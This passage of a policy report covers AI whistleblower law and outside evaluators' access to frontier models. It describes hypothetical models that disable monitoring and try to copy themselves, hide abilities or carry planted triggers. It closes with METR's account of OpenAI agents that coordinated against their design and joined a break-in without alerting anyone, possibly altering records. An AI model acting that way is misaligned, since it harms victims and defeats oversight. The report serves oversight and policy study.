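Coxon got much more attention than Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, who had resigned earlier with a public letter saying "the world is in peril", according to 10News. Sharma also suggested that it was hard to ensure an organisation's principles truly guided what it did. Coxon's warning came after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, which probably made people more willing to listen.

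Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, including a special session, a committee on AI, and a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. But the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election, and its leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority.

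One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Officials can easily dismiss a general warning this way because it contains nothing specific for them to inspect.

New York City's council moved faster. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited AI whistleblowers to a hearing on 5 October, and Coxon agreed to testify. The council was considering bills that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines, let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances, and require outside validation of some systems before companies could deploy them in the city. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them. Coxon's warning thus helped bring companies before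 lawmakers, but a city has limited power over models that developers train and use elsewhere.

### Specific warnings and general ones

| Case | What the warning concerned | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | A contract that journalists could read | The press | OpenAI dropped the threat to equity |
| Kim at xAI, by his account | Missing safeguards for Grok | His supervisor | He lost his job and sued |
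| Monitoring at OpenAI | A gap in the testing of new models | Executives | They reportedly put speed first; new monitors came after the break-in |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Models' reasoning becoming harder to monitor | Managers, directors and people at other companies | They lost their jobs; OpenAI says for other reasons |
| Coxon at Anthropic | Danger to humanity from advanced AI | The public | Hearings and proposed laws |

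The clearest success was the campaign against the exit agreements. Journalists could quote the contract, the demand was simple, and OpenAI had little to lose by meeting it. The company would lose far more by delaying a model, so the same publicity might not have been enough to secure a delay.

The warnings about technical problems were more specific than Coxon's, but most of them stayed inside the companies. Confidentiality rules encourage this, because someone who goes public is safer making a broad prediction than describing a failed test. A way to report the failed test confidentially to someone who can inspect it would avoid this problem.

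Employees also have more influence when many of them object. OpenAI could dismiss three researchers and carry on, but it could not easily do the same with the 394 employees who, according to Korbak and colleagues, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". By late October the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House letter. The petition, the break-ins and the inquiries may each have contributed. At the example lab, only 20 people know about the strongest model, so the founder could replace everyone who objected to it.

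### What one owner's control adds

Most of these conflicts arose at OpenAI and Anthropic, where no single founder controls the vote. Confidentiality agreements, unsold equity and managers who want to meet a deadline can silence staff even at a company with an ordinary board.

A dominant owner mainly affects an employee's last chance to appeal inside the company. If OpenAI's executives ignore a warning, its directors or the foundation that appoints them can still step in. They may do nothing, as Balesni's case suggests, but they don't owe their positions to the chief executive alone. At xAI, Musk could end the dispute with one instruction if he agreed with the employee, but appealing to the board would be of little use if he didn't.

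A controlling owner may also find it easier to ignore outsiders, though some choose to cooperate. SpaceX's AI unit did not respond to the New York council's invitations, so the council subpoenaed it. Meta, where Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes, agreed to attend before the three companies that did so only after a warning.

These few cases can't show whether retaliation is more common at owner-dominated developers. Warnings that a manager acted on rarely make the news, so warnings seem to fail more often than they do. The public record also makes secretive companies look better than they are. Suppose an open developer and a secretive one each punish ten employees for raising concerns. If five go public at the open company and only one does at the secretive company, outsiders may conclude that the secretive company treats its staff better.

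Internal records would be better evidence. An assessor could ask the example lab for a list of every safety concern that staff raised in the past year, including who decided what to do about it and whether the person who raised it still works there. If each of the 400 staff had an independent 3% chance of raising a concern in a year, the lab should expect about 12, and the chance of none would be about one in 200,000. Even if the true rate were much lower, an empty record would more likely mean that staff don't trust the system than that they had nothing to report.

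## How to check whether the law protects an AI employee who reports

Staff who stay silent may be unsure whether the law would protect them. An assessor, or a worker thinking of reporting, can ask the seven questions below about each law that might apply. A bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, double back pay is no use to a contractor if the law covers only employees.

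| Question | California Labor Code section 1102.5 | SB 53's whistleblower provisions | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, volunteers, suppliers' staff and others | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
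| What may they report? | A breach of a federal, state or local law or rule | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or security weak enough to let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom? | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem | The employer, an authority or, under certain conditions, the public | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act |
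| What must they believe? | Reasonable cause to believe there is a breach | Reasonable cause to believe there is such a danger or breach | Reasonable grounds to believe the report is true | Reasonable belief |
| What retaliation is banned? | Any, even against someone the employer only suspects of reporting | Any | Any, including threats | Dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting, harassment and other discrimination |
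| What remedy follows? | Damages, legal fees, an early court order, and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Much the same | Each member state decides | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| Can a contract take the protection away? | A company policy cannot; an individual contract is less clear | No | No | No, and the employer cannot insist on arbitration first |

### California

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers employees in every industry. The law also protects an employee whose report is mistaken, if they had good reason to make it. The main limit is that the report must concern a breach of some law or rule.

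SB 53 made section 1102.5 more useful by setting new rules for AI developers. Any California employee can now report that a large developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own published safety framework. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, describes this as one of the Act's main successes.

The Act also lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law, but it isn't clear which employees. LawAI thinks a court could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrower reading would cover only the few people who handle catastrophic risks.

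The danger itself must also meet a strict definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
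- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A worker who claims retaliation must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This helps the worker in disputes like the one over Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI, in which the company gives a different reason. A judge can also order the developer to stop the retaliation before the case ends. According to the law's text on FindLaw, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

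The fines for retaliation are small. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, mentions penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the clause that Kodama and Chen quote applies that maximum to missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework, not to retaliation. The ordinary penalty of $10,000 is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". A developer that breaks a promise in its framework not to retaliate might face the larger fine, so an assessor should ask for such a promise.

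### Europe and New York

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. Since August 2026 it has also covered reports of AI Act breaches, for employees whose contracts fall under EU law. The Directive extends to contractors, and to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. It protects a person who goes public if the authorities have failed to act in time or if danger is imminent.

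To be protected, a report must concern a breach of the law, so reporting a danger alone is not enough. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a failed safety test could be a breach. That depends on whether the Act applies to a model still in internal use, which is unsettled.

Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also promised not to retaliate against anyone who learns of a systemic risk through work for them and tells the authorities. The wording seems to include contractors, though a contractor probably could not sue a company for breaking the promise. Kodama and Chen add that the European AI Office accepts reports through an online tool.

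New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It appears to leave whistleblowing to New York's general law, which is broader than California's. According to LawAI, New York's law covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a significant danger to even one person.

### The bill in Congress

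The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025; S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House) would be the first federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced it in May 2025. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days.

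Neither chamber appeared to have passed the bill by early December 2026. BillTrack50 lists the bill's referral to a Senate committee in May 2025 as the last action, and LegisTrack's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows the House version in committee too.

In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate had only a committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). It is uncertain whether the final text will include the amendment.

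Samp, Tobey and colleagues write in *US Federal* that a broader House draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. The draft would override some state AI laws, so an assessor should check how it would affect SB 53. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers expect the draft to fail.

Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats take over the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Whistleblower protection already has support from both parties, so the change in majority may matter less for it than for other AI laws.

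### A failed safety test at the example lab

Suppose the example lab is in California and earned more than $500 million last year. A contractor who maintains its testing software learns that the lab's strongest model failed a safety test and that staff are still using it, which no law clearly forbids.

Section 1102.5 probably won't help the contractor, who is not an employee and has no obvious breach to report. But LawAI thinks a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to count them as an employee. The lab's published safety framework might also say that staff must stop using a model that fails this test. If so, the lab has broken SB 53 by continuing to use the model, and an employee could report that.

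SB 53's protection for reporting dangers excludes contractors. The EU Directive doesn't apply to a contractor working in California under a Californian contract. The federal bill would cover that contractor, but it isn't law. In New York, the contractor would have a good claim under existing general law if the danger was substantial and specific.

The contractor in California therefore has little protection, even for telling a manager. They should speak to a lawyer before reporting to anyone. They could also use Third Opinion, a service from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative. It lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

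An employee who runs the lab's safety tests is in a better position, since they almost certainly count as a covered employee under SB 53. Their protection then depends on what the test found:

- **The model disabled its monitoring and tried to copy itself elsewhere.** Evading control is on the list, so the employee is probably protected if the result gives good reason to fear harm on the required scale.
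- **The model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon.** The employee is probably protected, because such a weapon could easily injure more than 50 people.
- **The model planned cyberattacks for a user, and each could cause tens of millions of dollars of damage.** The employee is probably not protected, because a person directs the attacks and the damage is too small.

The third result is close to a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), in which the company also misrepresents its test results in public. An employee of a large developer could now report that misrepresentation as a breach of SB 53, even if the attacks themselves fell below the threshold.

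With either of the first two results, the employee could tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a suitable member of the safety team. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. SB 53 would not clearly protect the employee for telling a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR.

### Gaps that critics want to close

Under SB 53, a worker must judge the scale of a possible disaster before knowing whether it is safe to report the danger. A risk of 49 deaths would not be enough to qualify for protection, and LawAI points out that neither would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, gives the example of a chatbot that fosters emotional attachments and contributes to psychotic episodes. The danger is real but probably not "catastrophic" under SB 53, though Gantt argues that the federal bill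 would cover it.

A weakness of the federal bill is that it protects workers who report a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not those who report only the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove those words because an employer could cite any response, however superficial, as a defence. If the example lab had reduced the model's permissions slightly after the failed test, a court might have to decide whether that response was appropriate before it could protect the worker who objected.

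While SB 53 was going through the legislature, amendments removed its protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty for other violations from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late changes.

Gaps in legal protection could make a report much less likely at the example lab. Suppose legal protection raises a person's chance of reporting a danger from 1% to 5%. If the law protected all 20 people who know about the strongest model, the chance of at least one report would be 64%, as calculated earlier. If 12 of the 20 were contractors or worked outside safety, and so had no protection, the chance would be 41%.

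Outside evaluators have even less protection. An evaluator usually works for a separate organisation, which may test a model under an unpaid partnership. Gitau and colleagues conclude that such an evaluator would be neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer, so even the federal bill would not protect the evaluator from the developer. They propose covering anyone to whom a developer has given access under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues add that a developer can cut off testers who find something inconvenient.

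Experience in finance suggests that these definitions matter. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed a law to protect employees of listed companies who report fraud. Gitau and colleagues recount that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company. Congress later added subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled that the law also covered contractors' staff.

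Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects a worker who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect this if other channels had failed or seemed futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent, but never for classified information. Such protection would be new in American law, though the EU has similar rules. It is also the proposal with the greatest security risk, because a newspaper story about a failed test could show an attacker what the model can do.

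The federal remedies could come too late. The example lab used its model internally for five months before releasing it. If it had dismissed a worker on the first day of that period, and the worker had complained immediately, the worker might still have been unable to sue until a month after the release. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to protect the worker's job in the meantime, as California courts can. They also propose treating any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

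Double back pay is worth much less if it excludes equity, and the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Without the equity, double back pay for one year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about the same as one year's full pay. They want the bill to mention equity explicitly, protect workers whose visas depend on their employer, and fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine would be $5 million, 500 times California's penalty.

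The federal bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but companies could still ask staff to sign one, and signing might be enough to silence them. The Securities and Exchange Commission bans the agreements themselves when they discourage reports to it, and Sayidali and colleagues cite one case that led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 already prohibits such contracts for covered employees.

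Even a protected report may achieve nothing. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a danger doesn't involve breaking the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The safety tester at the example lab might keep their job, but their report might not stop the founder from using the model.

### What employers fear

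Employers worry that a broad law would protect theft. A rival could hire an engineer, obtain the secrets behind a model, and call the transfer whistleblowing. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, treats this as a serious concern. Companies would have less reason to invest in research if competitors could quickly get the results, and publishing details of a dangerous ability could help someone copy it.

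The usual way to reduce the risk of leaks is to limit who may receive a report. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to officials and to people inside the company, but not reports to competitors, journalists or campaign groups. LawAI suggests that a law could go further and protect only reports to one secure government office. That would make leaks less likely, but a single office can fail, as OSHA did with David Lochridge's complaint about OceanGate.

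A worker can often report a danger without revealing much. The example lab's tester could tell an official which test the model failed, when it failed, and who decided to keep using the model. The tester wouldn't have to hand over the model's weights or training methods. If the official needed more, an inspector could examine the records at the lab.

Trade-secret law still creates a problem for employees who report a danger that breaks no law. Since 2016 a federal statute has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The federal AI bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting but doesn't extend that immunity. A company could therefore argue that a worker who revealed a secret to warn of a legal danger had acted unlawfully and lost the bill's protection. Congress could prevent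 this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of substantial and specific dangers.

Employers may also fear that a poor worker will make a report to avoid dismissal. California's law addresses this by letting a company discipline an employee for unrelated conduct, even while a court order protects the employee from retaliation. The company needs good records of its reasons, because it has to meet a high standard of proof.

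### An internal channel when the owner controls management

SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must give the person monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

These rules are weaker at an owner-dominated developer. If a report accuses the founder, it goes to other officers and directors, whom the founder can replace. The company's lawyers may run the channel, although their duty is to the company, not the person reporting. LawAI also notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. At the example lab, 20 people know about the strongest model. If only four of them are covered employees, and only covered employees can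 use the channel, the founder can narrow an anonymous report about the model to those four people.

An employee can use the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the Act.

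A sound channel at the example lab would need more than the legal minimum:

- **Outside intake.** An independent firm receives the reports and removes details that could identify the sender. The founder can't dismiss the firm alone or read its files.
- **Access for everyone who might see a danger.** Contractors, evaluators and staff outside the safety team can use it, which also makes it harder to guess who sent a report.
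- **A route to independent directors.** The firm sends serious reports straight to directors whom the founder did not choose and can't remove.
- **A way out of the company.** If the directors don't respond within a fixed period, such as 30 days, the firm helps the person take the report to a suitable authority.
- **Protection for honest mistakes.** The lab promises in writing not to punish anyone who reports in good faith.

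A way to report outside the lab matters most where the founder may be able to remove every director. In that case, the firm should go directly to the authority, with the reporter's consent.

The lab should also publish figures on the channel's use, including how many reports it received, how many led to a change, how long answers took, and how many of the staff who reported under their own names still worked there a year later. Annual figures would be safer than quarterly ones. If the lab receives about 12 reports a year, a quarterly total would be only about three, and colleagues might guess who made them.

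Gitau and colleagues describe the AI Whistleblower Initiative's campaign to get developers to publish their reporting policies. A published policy lets staff and outsiders see what the company has promised, but it doesn't show whether anyone trusts the reporting channel enough to use it. An assessor could arrange with the independent directors to send a harmless test report about a made-up problem, then see how long the first reply takes and whether the founder tries to find out who sent the report.

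## How to give outside evaluators useful access

A worker can tell an official that a model failed a test, but someone from outside the company then has to examine the model and the records. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate the terms of access in private, and those terms determine what the results can show. The example lab would have to make eight decisions in order, because each one limits the next. As before, testing during internal use counts as pre-deployment evaluation.

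### Choose the question

If an agreement only promises to test a model "for safety", the two sides can disagree afterwards about what the evaluator should have looked at. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describe four kinds of test:

- whether the model could help someone cause large-scale harm if nothing held it back;
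- whether it tends to deceive people, cheat or pursue goals that nobody gave it;
- whether its safeguards hold when someone attacks them;
- how much the model helps a malicious person carry out a harmful task in practice.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as the model, because a model can do harm without being put on sale, and because the risk depends partly on who may use it and who makes the safety decisions. Evaluators can answer narrow questions more firmly, but broad questions are more likely to reveal unexpected problems. One compromise is to agree on a few narrow questions and let the evaluator add others as issues emerge.

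Suppose the example lab agrees to let an evaluator examine whether its strongest model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and whether staff are using the model within the limits in the lab's published safety framework. The evaluator can investigate the first question by testing the model, but needs access to records and staff for the second.

### Choose an evaluator

A government body doesn't need the developer's money and can work with classified information about weapons. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and later renegotiated them. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI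 versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none.

But CAISI is small, and its independence is in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the government had asked CAISI staff to report informally to the White House. Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

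The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An assessor who hears that CAISI has tested a model should therefore ask the developer what CAISI tested and what it found.

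The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. But it depends on American companies for many of the most capable models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute, saying it wanted to ensure American systems were secure before partners received them (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model within a month. The administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

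Private evaluators are less exposed to changes of government. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research have specialised skills and publish much of their work, but they have few staff and rely on developers to keep inviting them. Commercial firms can grow with demand, but their income may depend on the companies they test. If no organisation has all the skills needed, several can work together. The example lab could ask CAISI to test for biological weapons risks and hire a private auditor to check how its staff use the model.

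### Set the depth of access

The simplest form of access lets an evaluator send requests to the model and read its replies. Suppose an evaluator makes 300 independent requests to the example lab's model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At a million uses a day, that could still mean up to about 10,000 failures a day.

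The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so bringing it down to one failure a day would take about 3 million trials. The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 requests were 30 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the model treated all rewordings of a question alike, the evaluator would have only ten independent trials and a limit of about 26%.

Even 3 million trials might miss bad behaviour, because a model could behave badly only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, or behave well because it detects a test. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling can't efficiently cover everything people might type, and that the results depend on how skilfully the evaluator words the requests. They propose three levels of access, each including everything in the previous one.

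| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Requests and replies, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training, the option to switch filters off, and basic information about training and safeguards | That a dangerous ability or flaw exists, if a test finds one. A clean result rules out little beyond obvious problems |
| AL2 | The ability to retrain the model on new examples, the probability it gives each possible next word, and a detailed description of the company's own tests | What the model could do if someone retrained it, how likely certain rare replies are, and whether the company's test methods were sound |
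| AL3 | The model's internal calculations, full test reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and the rules on staff access | Whether the company's reported results match its records, with better evidence on whether the model is hiding an ability or contains a planted trigger |

Suppose the lab's model refuses to discuss dangerous viruses. With AL1, an evaluator can test a version without safety training, but that version might still do badly because nobody has drawn out its full ability. With AL2, the evaluator can train it on relevant examples and measure how much it improves. An evaluator worried about one particular reply can also calculate how likely it is by multiplying the probabilities of its words. If the model gave that reply once in 100,000 requests, 300 trials would almost certainly miss it.

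At AL3, an evaluator can check the model's internal calculations for signs that it is deliberately doing badly. This has worked on models with public weights, but Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the result. They think leading companies could already provide AL2.

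An agreement should list each item of access instead of only naming a level. Charnock and colleagues include the model's raw reasoning in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the same three levels, put it at AL2. A developer could promise "AL1" and withhold the raw reasoning an evaluator expected.

### Add records, training data and staff

Evaluators can't settle some questions by running more trials on a model. The example lab has enough spare computing power to have trained a second frontier model, which its computing logs might reveal but requests to the first model would not. The logs could also show that staff had used the strongest model for a purpose that the safety framework prohibits.

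Knowing what is in the training data helps an evaluator decide what to test. If the lab included thousands of papers on making viruses more infectious, the evaluator should test that subject thoroughly. If the lab left them out, a poor score is more likely to mean that the model lacks the knowledge, although it might still have learned the subject from related material.

Records of the company's own tests can expose selective reporting. If a lab ran a test 20 times and published only the best result, an outside evaluator could happen to get an equally good result in one short session with the model. The other 19 results would show how unusual that was. Staff can explain why a run is missing, whether a manager overruled someone, and which results worried them. But people forget, and some may be afraid to speak, so the evaluator should compare their accounts with the records.

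Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions:

- At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor can describe that system, provided the company's information is accurate.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information and takes less of the company's word for it. The auditor can also draw conclusions about how the company manages risk, including risk from internal use.
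- At AAL-3, the auditor makes fewer assumptions still and can speak with more confidence about the full range of the company's systems and procedures, but can't yet rule out a serious deception.
- At AAL-4, continuous checks that can withstand deception allow the auditor to rule out any that would materially change the conclusions.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, so no auditor can currently rule out that a determined founder is hiding something.

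The two scales measure different things. For example, if the lab's founder gave an evaluator complete (AL3) access to a harmless copy but kept the dangerous model in another building, the evaluator could reliably conclude very little about the lab.

### Fix the time

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Extra documents also help little if evaluators don't have time to read them.

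A longer evaluation takes more staff time and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model, so the version on sale is no longer the one the evaluator tested. Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, because evaluators who can see the model's word probabilities get more precise results from fewer trials.

The example lab has less reason to hurry than most. Its five months of internal use include about 108 business days, so a 20-day evaluation that started on the first day would finish four months before release. It would be even better to let the evaluator start before staff do, because some dangers come from internal use itself.

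### Protect the secrets

The RUSI report's Access–Risk Matrix rates seven kinds of access for security risks such as theft and accidental exposure. A risk is high if the access is a main way to cause the harm and the harm would be much harder to cause without it. It is medium if the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and low if the access contributes only indirectly. The table covers five kinds of access and lists the precautions that Hurel and colleagues suggest for the high risks.

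| What the evaluator can do | Risks rated high | Possible precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read replies | Finding ways around safeguards | A time limit, and a procedure for reporting flaws privately |
| Read weights and internal calculations | Theft of the model; accidental exposure | A secure environment that prevents copying, with logs of every session |
| Change weights or safety controls | Tampering; removal of safeguards; use for real-world harm; access that continues after the evaluation | An isolated copy, and accounts that expire automatically |
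| Read training data | Someone using the methods to build a similar model; accidental exposure | Access only to what the evaluator needs, and a ban on competing use |
| Read the company's test results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling and staff training |

Hurel and colleagues based these ratings on published research, reported incidents and discussions with experts, and describe them as indicative. The ratings don't measure how often such harm happens, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers' staff were among the 39 experts who contributed, so an assessor might expect the researchers to take companies' security worries seriously.

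Even so, the matrix doesn't justify refusing all access. Every kind of access carries some risk, including the ordinary kinds developers already allow, and each high rating has a matching precaution. The example lab could let an evaluator read its test results and usage logs on site, with no way to copy them. If the evaluator needed to retrain the model, the lab could provide a separate copy and delete it afterwards.

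### Settle who may publish

An evaluator who can publish freely gives the public the most information, but may reveal a flaw before the developer has fixed it. At the other extreme, a developer that must approve every word can bury the result. There are two useful options in between:

- The developer may remove certain kinds of information, such as attack instructions and trade secrets. The evaluator marks each removal and says whether it affects the conclusions.
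- The evaluator publishes a summary, and sends the full report to the directors and sometimes a regulator.

Brundage and colleagues support the second option, and would also let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The example lab could combine the two and set a deadline for its comments. Whatever else the lab may remove, the evaluator should always be free to say that the evaluation took place, on what terms, and whether the lab ended it early.

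### Decide what follows a bad result

The lab and the evaluators should agree on the consequences of a bad result before anyone sees the results, because the lab will want to reinterpret a bad result when a launch is approaching. The mildest response is to fix the problem and repeat the test. The lab could also restrict internal use, delay the release or inform an authority.

The lab's response to a failure should depend on the harm it could cause. If the model gives an untrained person a workable plan for a biological weapon, one confirmed case is enough to stop the release. For minor errors, the lab could set a maximum failure rate. But "no failures in 300 trials" would be a weak standard for anything serious. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass 74% of the time, and could then fail 1,000 times a day if it were used a million times a day.

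A repeat test needs new questions, since the lab could otherwise train the model to handle only the ones it failed. It should also have a set date, so that the lab can't describe a fix as "in progress" until after the launch. Developers sometimes act on bad results, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when government testers got past their filters. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* uses public evidence to examine how companies respond. Such evidence can't include warnings a company ignored in private, so the lab's agreement should require it to answer each finding in writing.

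### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of their access unusually clearly.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back to fill gaps they had found in the data. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether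 the test itself contributed.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. Nor could they question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing too.

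METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task. METR found a few that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

METR also checked whether the data was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR couldn't tell from these how many other agents had stayed out of it. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much larger set from agents that used the message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other evaluators could use the same method whenever a developer chooses which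 data to hand over.

METR said it couldn't rule out that agents had altered or deleted some of the records. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the incident, and METR said it also couldn't rule out that the model had misled the investigators, though they didn't catch it doing so.

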